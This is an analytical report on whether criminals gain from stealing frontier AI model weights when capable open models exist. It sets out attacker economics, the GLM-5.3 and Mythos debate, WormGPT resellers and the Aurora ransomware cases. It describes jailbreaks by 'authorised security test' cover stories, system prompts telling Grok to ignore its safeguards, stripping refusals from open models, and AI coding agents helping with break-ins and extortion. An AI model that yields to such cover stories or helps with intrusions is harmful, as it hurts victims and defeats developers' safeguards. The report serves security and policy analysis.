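# Whether criminals gain anything from stolen frontier AI weights when capable open models exist

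## Model weights, criminals and the ways to profit from a theft

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how the model processes information and generates responses, as *No one is safe* (2026), a ProtoThema news article on security at AI companies, explains. Anyone with a copy of the files that hold the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time) are an obvious target for theft.

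Most of the worry about stolen model weights concerns theft by governments. Criminals who want money are a different case, because they can already download capable models for free and buy stolen logins to the best commercial ones. Whether a stolen frontier model would earn them more depends mostly on how much better it is than what they have, and for how long.

### What a copy gives its holder

The US research organisation RAND (2024) focused on protecting model weights because they are the product of everything expensive in developing an AI model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in training methods. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only two more things to use the model. The first is hardware for inference, which means running the trained model to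 produce output. RAND estimated that inference costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word). The second is the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. It is also hard to keep secret, since many employees need to know it and one engineer can memorise it.

A stolen copy is also outside the developer's control. Most people use a commercial model through hosted access, sending requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them and ban accounts. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, so a criminal needs a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what it was trained to refuse. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND study's first author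 explains what happens to these defences after a theft. The developer can no longer monitor use, because requests never reach its servers. The copied model still refuses certain requests, but the holder can remove the refusals with a little further training. However, the holder doesn't get any improvements the developer makes after the theft.

Criminals can get all of this freedom at no charge from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Nobody monitors its use either, and criminals can remove its refusals in the same way. A stolen model is therefore only worth more to them if it is more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open ones, but that closed models are on average more capable. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the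 weights and sells only access, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. Some companies do both. In 2024, Nevo described the French company Mistral as publishing its smaller models and charging for access to its larger ones.

A withheld model is a closed model that only its developer or approved users can use. If a closed model is on public sale, a criminal can use much of its ability through someone else's login. A withheld model has few logins to steal, so stealing the weights may be the only way to gain access.

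### Criminals on RAND's scale

This section covers groups that steal for money, and includes states and rival companies only as possible buyers. RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, according to the attackers' people, time, money and starting advantages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full definitions, which the table below condenses.

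| Category and RAND's title | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted attacks |
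| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | World-renowned criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few most important operations of the most capable states |

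The category titles are only examples, and the definitions override them. Each category also includes the abilities of those below it. RAND grades the operation, so the same gang can work at OC2 when it attacks thousands of companies at once and at OC3 when it spends months on one. A criminal attempt on a frontier developer would need an OC3 effort. Nevo said money is usually the motive at the lower levels, though some hackers do it for fun.

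RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside the syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. A criminal group can also work through insiders, since RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribing and extorting staff. In a rough calculation by Nevo, 50 employees can read the full weights, and management is 98 percent sure of each one's loyalty. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 are loyal is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent is made up, but similar figures also imply a substantial risk, and a bribe could well cost less than paying ten hackers for months.

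RAND also defined five corresponding security levels, with level 3 needed to stop an OC3 operation. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that neither company fully meets level 3, according to *חשש בארה"ב* on the Israeli site ynet. Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

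Coverage of the report has focused on China. The report also implies that a serious criminal syndicate might well fail to steal model weights, but difficulty alone doesn't rule out a theft, so it matters what the syndicate would gain.

### Four ways to make money from the files

A criminal group can profit most directly from stolen weights by using the model in its own crimes, for example to find weaknesses in victims' networks or to write fraudulent messages. The group earns more only if the model makes its attacks more frequent, more successful or more lucrative.

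A group can also keep the files and sell access to the model, much as the developer does but without the safeguards. It would have to compete with underground sellers who already offer access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to Google's threat analysts, as reported in LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. Some of those sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that even a state such as Russia could profit from offering a stolen model publicly, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. The one exception Banerjee allows is a model that the developer had withheld from the public and that offers top performance for its price.

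Criminals can also demand a ransom. In data extortion, they demand money in return for not publishing stolen files. In encryption extortion, they lock the victim's files and demand money for the key, which requires the ability to tamper with the originals but not a copy of them. Attackers have already built tools for something similar. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that deployed a program designed to destroy AI model files. A developer with good backups can recover from that kind of attack, but backups don't protect against the publication of stolen files.

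Finally, the group can sell the files themselves to other criminals, a rival company or an intelligence service. The seller gets a single payment and needs no hardware to run the model.

These four methods interfere with one another. A ransom demand alerts the developer, who will then look for the copy and for whoever is running it. If the developer refuses and the criminals publish the weights as threatened, everyone has the model and nobody will pay for access to it. A group that wanted to combine the methods would use the model quietly first and make its demand last, although by then the model would be older and the threat weaker.

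### Working out the gain

What matters to the group is the marginal value of the weights, meaning what they would earn beyond the best alternative already at hand. As a formula:

**Net gain = (monthly earnings with the stolen model − monthly earnings with the best alternative) × months until open models catch up − cost of the theft − extra cost of running the model**

A hypothetical gang that breaks into companies and extorts them earns $400,000 a month using a free open-weight model and a few stolen accounts. With a stolen frontier model it would earn $500,000. The first term is the difference, $100,000 a month, because the gang would have made the rest anyway. If open models match the stolen one after five months, the advantage is worth $500,000 in total. The theft costs $300,000 in wages, tools and perhaps a bribe. Running the stolen model costs $20,000 a month more than running the alternative,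 or $100,000 over the five months. The gang's net gain is $100,000.

That margin is thin and easily lost. Each month of advantage is worth $80,000 after running costs, so the gang needs 3.75 months to recover the $300,000 it spent on the theft. If the theft costs $1 million, the top of RAND's range for OC3, it needs 12.5 months. Failed attempts add to the cost. If one attempt in four succeeds and each costs $300,000, a successful theft costs $1.2 million on average, and the gang needs 15 months.

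A gang's advantage from stolen weights begins when its copy works, which may be well after the model's release. If open models trail a new frontier model by eight months and the gang has its copy working three months after release, five months remain. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation appears. Nevo answered that it depends on the purpose, because someone who wants to do one terrible thing with a model does not care that a better one exists. A gang in a competitive business has more reason to care. It may lose its advantage even before open models catch up, if stolen accounts give it access to a newer closed model that works at least as well as the stolen one.

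Ransoming or selling the weights brings in one payment instead of monthly earnings, so the gain depends on how much that payment exceeds what the gang would have made from ordinary victims in the same time. If a developer would pay $2 million and the gang could have extorted $1.5 million elsewhere, the weights are worth $500,000 to it, minus any extra cost of attacking a harder target. The gang doesn't have to run the model, and how quickly open models catch up matters only because it affects the price.

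### The public record

As of early December 2026, no criminal group is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier developer's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by anyone as of December 2025, and none has been confirmed in the news since. People with legitimate access did leak the weights of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a Mistral model in 2024.

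The lack of publicly known thefts is stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. A gang that wants a ransom usually threatens publicity, and one that wants a buyer usually has to advertise, so either theft would probably have become public. A gang that used the model itself would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

The closest criminal case involves Mistral's source code. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP spread a worm through widely used software packages, and Mistral said the attackers had compromised a system for managing its code. The group then advertised about 450 of the company's code repositories, roughly 5 gigabytes, for $25,000, and threatened to release them for free if no buyer appeared within a week, according to TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*. Mistral said the attackers had reached only certain non-core repositories and had not touched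 its research environments. In September another seller claimed a second breach, of which Mistral found no evidence, and offered what looked like the same material, with at least four repository names in common. Neither listing offered weights, and RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, hundreds of times the size of the first listing.

In December 2026, the ransomware gang INC Ransom made a larger claim, saying it had taken about 650 gigabytes from the chipmaker Nvidia, and gave the company 21 days to respond. Nvidia had not confirmed the breach when Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* reported it. The files the gang lists include chip documentation, firmware, prototype projects and data centre plans, but no model weights.

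## Three views of what stolen weights are worth to criminals

No criminal theft of frontier weights is on record, so writers on the subject infer what stolen weights would be worth from what the models can do and what criminals already have. Some think stolen weights would add little to what a gang can get for free, while others think they would add real hacking ability. A third view is that running the model matters less than ransoming or selling the files. Most of these writers were discussing open models or government policy, so their conclusions don't always apply to criminal gangs.

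Much of the dispute concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities and could write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), set out a plan to withhold the model from public sale and let large technology companies and over 40 other organisations use it to repair their software before criminals had anything similar.

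### The case that stolen weights add little

Banerjee argues that frontier weights aren't worth much at the margin if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee was discussing a sale to a foreign government, but the argument is stronger for a criminal gang. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it greatly speeds up AI research, which a ransomware gang doesn't do. However, the post is a quick list that took about an hour to write, and the measured lag is longer than a couple of months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

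In April, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an attacker with the weights would also need enough computing power and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Lambert guessed that the computing power would cost around $10,000 a day for a model the size of Mythos. So the best attackers would get better tools, but most people who could download the weights couldn't use them. RAND had named only hardware and the network's architecture as requirements. A gang that stole the weights without Anthropic's harness would have to build or adapt another, which would probably slow it down but not stop it.

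Lambert went further on October 6, in a post that Blanco (2026) summarised in Spanish in *GLM-5.3*. By then the Chinese company Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Lambert thought had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and more than a month had passed with little public evidence of new harm. Lambert concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert still expected more security incidents and thought a leak would be bad for society, but expected it to speed up existing trends rather than suddenly increase the risk.

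On October 30, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and several reported hacks, Lambert took back part of the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He still largely stood by the earlier post but was nervous about it, and noted that he was not a security expert. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He gave more credit to people who had warned of a new era of instability. He still argued that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

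Even the October 6 version doesn't show that a theft would be unprofitable. Lambert asked whether society could cope if everyone had Mythos. In that case, defenders would use the model too, and criminals would compete for the same victims. A gang that stole the weights, however, might be the only criminal group with the model. Its gain could be very large for the gang but too small to notice in the worldwide cost of cybercrime. Anthropic's announcement put that cost at perhaps $500 billion a year, so an extra $50 million would raise it by 0.01 percent.

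Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, is more helpful on what an ordinary criminal needs. His June 2026 article *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS had obtained the hacker's files from a server he was using for attacks. He was not very skilled, but he gave the models vague instructions and they found the exposed services, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. He told them the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on.

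Uren concluded that everyday hacking no longer requires a frontier model, and that the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model, on his own computer. He thought that efforts to keep dangerous models away from criminals would fail and that governments should work on better security instead. The 14 break-ins are good evidence that a weak hacker can profit from models that are no longer at the frontier. The claim about Qwen is Uren's inference, since the hacker didn't use it. Uren also conceded that in June open models could speed up an expert's work but couldn't run a whole campaign on their own. A stolen frontier model might have been able to, so his argument is weaker for a gang that wants to automate its attacks.

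Another argument for this view would hold even if open models were years behind. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that ransomware gangs already have access to as many victims as their business model needs. If that's right, even a much more capable stolen model would add little to their income by finding more ways into companies.

### The case that they add real hacking ability

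RAND stated the most general version of this view in 2024, before any model had abilities like those of Mythos. It argued that anyone with the weights can readily abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND didn't compare this with what the thief could already do. But it left published models out of its study because securing a particular copy has no value once anyone can download the model. So RAND's argument applies only where the stolen model can do something that the free ones can't.

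Rob Wiblin thought that Mythos was such a model. Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, and in a recording of April 9, *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), he called it the first AI model that would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. His reasons came mostly from Anthropic's own documents:

- Anthropic's previous model turned the flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits 1 percent of the time, and Mythos did so 72 percent of the time.
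- Engineers with no security training asked Mythos to look for flaws overnight and had working exploits in the morning.
- Mythos was the first model to carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish, a job that would take a human expert days.
- Software makers had so far repaired only about 1 percent of the flaws it had found.

The last of these matters most to a thief. A gang with a copy of Mythos that week could have searched the same software and found many of the same flaws before fixes existed, even if its staff couldn't have found them unaided.

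Anthropic made a similar case more cautiously in its announcement. It said that AI had sharply reduced the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that without safeguards, attacks of all kinds could become more frequent and destructive. It warned that the consequences could be severe if these abilities spread to people who wouldn't use them safely, which it expected to happen before long. That expectation weakens the case that a stolen copy is worth a lot, because faster spread increases the total danger but reduces what any one thief gains from having the ability early.

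Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *Claude Mythos #2* that withholding the model had been necessary and that every alternative was vastly worse. He also answered Lambert's point that little harm had followed from GLM-5.3. In *AI #192*, published on October 29, he wrote that major damage had not yet occurred because security testers had carried out most of the autumn's important hacks, but that this would not last. He may be right, but his explanation of why harm might still come isn't evidence that it will.

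Some security experts think that Anthropic oversold Mythos. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter in June that called models of this class quite good but not uniquely good at finding and weaponising vulnerabilities. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and did especially well at writing working exploits. Stamos was trying to get the US government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, so he had a reason to play down the difference. But even he said the model had an edge in writing exploits, which is what a criminal would want it for.

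The strongest reply to Banerjee is that a couple of months of advantage can be enough to make the theft profitable. Nicholas Carlini, a leading security researcher at Anthropic, said he had found more bugs in a few weeks with Mythos than in the rest of his life. Suppose the stolen model adds $2 million a month to a gang's income instead of the $100,000 in the earlier example. Two months of advantage would then bring in $4 million, and the theft would pay even if it cost $1 million. Banerjee considers how long the advantage lasts but doesn't estimate how much each month is worth.

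Mythos Preview's advantage over open models lasted less than five months from its announcement. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August, and on September 29 researchers at Anthropic wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived. They could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques between 64 and 100 percent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). A gang that stole Mythos Preview today would get little that it couldn't download. The claim that stolen weights add real ability therefore has to be about newer models and has to be justified again every few months.

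### Capability and freedom from monitoring

Stolen weights offer a criminal higher capability and freedom from monitoring. RAND's warning about abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" is mainly about the freedom, while Wiblin's warning is about capability. Open weights already give a criminal that freedom, so theft adds the combination of both.

| Source of the model | Hacking ability | Monitoring | Refusals |
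|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or stolen account on a commercial service | Near the frontier, where the developer's safeguards allow it | The developer logs requests and can ban the account | The user needs a jailbreak or a cover story |
| Open-weight model on the criminal's own hardware | Some months behind | None | The user can remove them |
| Stolen frontier model on the criminal's own hardware | At the frontier when stolen, then ageing | None | The user can remove them |

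Freedom from monitoring was valuable to criminals before capable open models existed. The security researcher Joshua Saxe wrote in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that even if attackers kept their fake accounts open and persuaded a commercial model to help, the developer kept a record. If anyone discovered the attack later, that record would expose their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thought this risk had helped to limit criminal use of AI, and that GLM-5.2, Zhipu's previous open model, had removed it.

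The hacker in Uren's column did not seem to worry about logs. But he was careless in general, and left his own CV on the server he attacked from. An established gang with more to lose would probably care more about them, so Saxe and Uren may each be right about a different kind of criminal.

The freedom also depends on where the model runs. One reader of Saxe's post replied that large open models are hard to set up, and that using them through an outside provider exposes the user to monitoring again. A gang that wants privacy therefore needs its own hardware for an open model as well as for a stolen one. The hardware cost is a disadvantage of stolen weights only to the extent that it exceeds the cost for an open model.

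Stolen weights are worth only what they add to a criminal's best alternative. Suppose a gang would earn $500,000 a month with a stolen frontier model, $380,000 with only an open model and $350,000 with only stolen accounts. The stolen weights earn $120,000 more than the open model because they are more capable, and $150,000 more than the accounts because nobody is watching and nobody can cut them off. Adding these differences to get $270,000 would count the benefit twice. The gang gains at most $120,000, and less if it could combine the alternatives, using accounts for requests that look innocent and the open model for the rest. If that combination earns $400,000, as in the earlier example, the stolen weights add $100,000.

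Safeguards can change these figures. Stamos said that Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same base as Mythos 5, but the company retrained it to refuse offensive hacking and put a separate filter in front of it. A stolen Fable login therefore gives a criminal much of the model's general ability, but not the part most useful for breaking into networks. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards, though they were testing their own company's product, and more determined attackers may do better. If safeguards hold up better than they did against Uren's hacker, accounts become a poorer substitute for stolen weights. Open models are then the main alternative, and the value of stolen weights depends mostly on how far open models lag behind the frontier.

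### The case for ransom and resale

A gang might also hold stolen weights for ransom or resell them, and never run the model. Nobody seems to have published a full argument that this is where the weights' value to criminals lies, although parts of one exist. Banerjee considers a sale to another state, which might pay $100 million or more, and then gives reasons to doubt it. Mascellino's report on the program that destroys AI model files shows that extortionists have already thought of using the files as leverage over a victim. The program carried an extortion contact address and worked through every version of a model on shared storage in one pass.

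One could argue that a gang would make more money by selling or ransoming stolen weights than by using them. Its earnings from using a model depend on its own hacking business, its hardware and the number of victims it can handle, while the price it can charge for the files depends on what they are worth to someone much richer. Wiblin reported in April that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, or about $2.5 billion a month. If publishing the weights of its best model would put even 1 percent of a month's revenue at risk, the company could lose $25 million, far more than the gang in the example could make by running the model. A buyer with large data centres could also get much more use out of the files than the gang could. Gangs also know how to extort companies over stolen data.

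This argument is reasonable, but it measures what the files are worth to the victim or buyer, and neither has to pay that much. A developer that pays a ransom can't verify that the gang has deleted its copies. Some victims refuse to pay on principle, as GMO did in October when hackers demanded what Mowshowitz called a huge ransom.

The figures may also overstate how much publication would hurt the developer. Banerjee expects a company that lost an unreleased model to put its best model on sale and undercut any rival service, though corporate bureaucracy might slow it down. A developer could also train a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to check whether another service is running a stolen copy. That would make the files less attractive to a buyer who wanted to sell access openly, but not to one who meant to keep the model private.

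Open models also reduce the gang's leverage, because a developer has less to fear if the gang publishes weights that free models can match. But the stolen model only needs to stay ahead of open models until someone pays.

### Four questions

Most of the disagreement comes down to facts about AI models and about crime:

1. How far do open models trail the best closed ones at hacking? Banerjee's argument needs a lag of a couple of months. The case for real added ability needs either a longer lag or a gang that can earn a great deal in a short one.
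2. What does it cost to run a stolen frontier model? RAND's estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens makes it sound trivial, and Lambert's guess of $10,000 a day does not. Both could be true at once, since $10,000 would buy two billion tokens at RAND's price and few gangs would need that many in a day.
3. Does a lack of capability limit what criminals earn? Wiblin and Anthropic's announcement assume that better hacking tools would lead to more harm. RUSI thinks that ransomware gangs are not short of victims, in which case even a large and lasting lead would bring them little.
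4. What would a developer pay to keep its weights private, and what would anyone else pay to have them? The case for ransom and resale rests almost entirely on the answer, and a high price would make the theft worthwhile even for a gang that couldn't run the model.

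## What criminals use now instead of stolen weights

Criminals can already use AI without stealing weights. They can buy a chatbot on an underground forum, run an open-weight model on their own machines, or use a commercial service through an ordinary, fraudulent or stolen account. Underground chatbots have had a lot of publicity, but investigators of actual break-ins keep finding that the criminals used commercial accounts.

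### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT was one of the first chatbots sold specifically to criminals. A seller calling himself Last announced it on Hack Forums, a popular underground forum, in March 2023 and released it that June. It ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model published by the research group EleutherAI in 2021. A subscription generally cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks.

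On August 8, 2023, the journalist Brian Krebs identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais told Krebs on Security (2023) that about 200 customers had paid. Even if all of them had paid the top monthly rate, revenue would have been only €20,000 a month. Morais said other coders had done about two-thirds of the work. He had begun blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime because he wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored rather than criminal. The team closed the service the day Krebs's article appeared and blamed the publicity.

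Morais admitted that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, except that it had a large dataset behind it. A reader commenting on Krebs's article asked how it could have any customers when people could run free uncensored models on an ordinary computer. Some buyers probably didn't know about the free models, and others may have paid to avoid setting one up.

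Other sellers soon took over the name. Simonovich got access to two chatbots that different people had advertised as WormGPT on another underground forum, BreachForums. One came from a seller called keanu in February 2025. When Simonovich asked it what model it used, it answered Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He also got it to output its system prompt, the hidden instructions a seller places ahead of every conversation. The instructions were to play a character and ignore Grok's safeguards. So keanu was connecting customers to xAI's own service with some added instructions.

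The other chatbot came from a seller called xzin0vich, whose channel on the messaging app Telegram had about 7,500 members. Its hidden instructions told it not to answer as the standard version of Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The chatbot also gave technical settings that match Mixtral's design. Simonovich was highly confident that it ran on Mixtral and thought the seller had probably trained it further on criminal material.

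The hidden instructions are the best part of this evidence, because a seller would have little reason to mention Mixtral in instructions for another model. The rest is weaker because chatbots often give wrong answers about which model they are, and a different model could have learned Mixtral's published settings from its training data.

Simonovich concluded that "WormGPT" had become a brand name for uncensored chatbots, and that their makers adapt existing models rather than build new ones. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also says these chatbots are usually cobbled together from open-source models and other tools. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, a security executive says the dark web has hundreds of uncensored models.

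Prices have fallen since 2023. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a chatbot called WormGPT 4 on sale from September 2025 at $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. A year's use cost about 70 percent less than the original WormGPT. A rival called KawaiiGPT was free, and its creator claimed over 500 registered users. At Unit 42's request, WormGPT 4 wrote a rudimentary but working program to lock the PDF files on a Windows computer. The developers wouldn't say which model they used. If they had a good model of their own, they would probably charge more than $220 for permanent access.

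Nobody in the criminal AI trade appears to own a frontier model. The sellers offer convenience, and their customers could get the same capabilities elsewhere for less.

### Open models without refusals

A gang with more technical skill can remove a model's refusals itself instead of relying on the seller. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals with about 2,200 hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at a cost of about $4,400, and that the altered model matched the original on science tests and lost only a few percent on some hacking tests. The $4,400 is about 1 percent of what the hypothetical gang described earlier earns in a month. Most gangs wouldn't have to spend that much, because they can copy a model someone else has altered. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has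 Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that altered open models are already fairly common on the public sharing site Hugging Face, mostly for security testing.

For hacking, a gang may not need to alter the model. The security company Irregular gave the official version of GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks, and it refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But Tom's Hardware reports that the official version refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. The results may differ because a request for one technical step in an attack looks much more innocent than an obviously harmful one. The US standards agency NIST found that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop exploits.

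Removing refusals is therefore a minor expense, and hardware is the main one. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, or individual weights, and few criminals own machines that can run it. Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?* predicts that the largest open models will attract mainly state hackers and organised criminal services, while less wealthy criminals will choose smaller models that fit on a workstation. This security vendor's forecast is plausible, but it isn't based on a count of what criminals run. If it is right, a typical criminal's private model is weaker than the best open model.

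A gang can avoid needing its own hardware by paying a hosting company to run the open model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had similar abilities to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. But the gang gives up most of the privacy that made an open model attractive, as it would with any outside provider.

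### Accounts on commercial services

Criminals still seem to prefer the well-known commercial models. Transmit Security reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more often than any other model. That is weak evidence on its own, since people everywhere talk about ChatGPT more than other models, and mentioning a product doesn't mean using it in a crime.

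Google's threat analysts have better evidence, reporting in February 2026 that criminals often struggle to develop capable models and depend on mature commercial ones instead. Some products advertised as private, custom-built criminal models turned out to be commercial services combined with open-source software, much like keanu's chatbot. According to OpenAI's 2026 threat report, which Transmit Security also summarises, the groups OpenAI observed rarely stick to one model or platform. Banning a group from one service may therefore only move its work to another.

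Some criminals open an account and lie about what they are doing, as the hacker in Uren's column did. Others use someone else's account with a stolen password or API key, a code that lets software use the service at the key owner's expense. Transmit Security cites Google's reporting that the theft and resale of these keys is an established problem.

Prices for stolen access are hard to find. The best figure is still the discount of up to 97 percent that Google's analysts found among underground sellers. At that discount, a gang would get $1,000 worth of use for $30, though the usual price is probably higher. Sellers can charge very little when the account's real owner pays the bill. If the seller also replaces blocked accounts, a ban is only a nuisance to the buyer.

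Developers have tried to make bans more effective, but criminals still use their models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and a defence contractor. They used it to find vulnerable targets, write malicious programs and sort the stolen data for ransom demands, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Claude harnessed in data extortion scheme*. Anthropic said it had since added defences, but its head of threat intelligence acknowledged that determined attackers sometimes evade them. Less than a year later, another extortion group was using a newer Claude model in much the same way.

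### The Aurora break-ins

Aurora is a ransomware group that began attacking companies in early 2026. In August, the security startup Gambit reported finding a server the group had accidentally left open to the internet. The server held 28 chat sessions between Aurora's hackers and the AI agent in SpaceX's coding tool Cursor. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI*, the hackers used the agent to help break into at least seven firms, including a Belgian chemical company, a German garage door maker and a title insurer in Louisiana.

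The counts of organisations vary because the sources count different things. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* reports that Gambit's logs cover ten target organisations and that Reuters confirmed breaches at seven or more of them. The security company CloudSEK (2026) examined the exposed files of an Aurora operator, apparently the same one, and found more than 20 compromised organisations in nine countries between April and July.

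The agent refused requests only a few times. After a refusal, the hacker usually started a new conversation, stressed that the work was a test, and carried on. Gambit's director of threat intelligence thought the agent probably made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster, because it did things they would otherwise have done by hand. The estimate comes from reading the logs, without a comparison group, and Reuters couldn't establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

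The agent's contribution was probably modest. The hackers gave it stolen passwords or an existing way into each network, so it didn't have to break in from outside. Most of its commands failed at the first attempt, and some never worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. CloudSEK found that most of the operator's exploits were unmodified copies of other people's published code. It also reported that the operator used Cursor in the final weeks covered by the files, which is hard to reconcile with Gambit's logs from April and May. If CloudSEK is right, much of the campaign may not have involved AI.

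Even so, the operator made money. CloudSEK obtained the record of one ransom negotiation and traced the payment with help from TRM Labs, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions. The wallet held 7 bitcoin, which CloudSEK thought had probably come from several victims.

Aurora used Sonnet 4.5, which Reuters describes as more basic than Anthropic's leading models. A stronger model was available for the same kind of work. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) describes another attacker who built ransomware tools with Cursor and Claude Opus 4.5. Aurora may have chosen Sonnet because it was cheaper or because it was good enough, but in either case the group doesn't seem to have been looking for the strongest model it could get, which is what a thief of frontier weights would want.

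### How the alternatives compare

| | Price | Ability | Risk of being cut off | Traces left with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground chatbot | Free to about €100 a month | That of the model underneath, which the buyer often can't identify | High, since the seller can disappear or lose access to the model | The seller can read requests, and so can the developer if the model is a commercial one |
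| Open-weight model on the criminal's own hardware | Free download, plus up to a few thousand dollars to remove refusals, plus hardware | Some months behind the frontier, or further if the hardware only fits a small model | None | None |
| Commercial account | Official price, or as little as 3 percent of it for stolen access | Near the frontier, except where safeguards hold | Bans are common enough that sellers offer replacements | The developer's logs, and payment details if the criminal used their own |

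The underground chatbots do badly by nearly every measure. Customers of keanu's chatbot were paying for a model that xAI could monitor and switch off. Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the seller's instructions and revoke the key, though he expected the sellers to keep adapting. Mistral cannot monitor or switch off a chatbot that runs on a private copy of Mixtral, but the chatbot's users still depend on the seller, as WormGPT's customers discovered in 2023.

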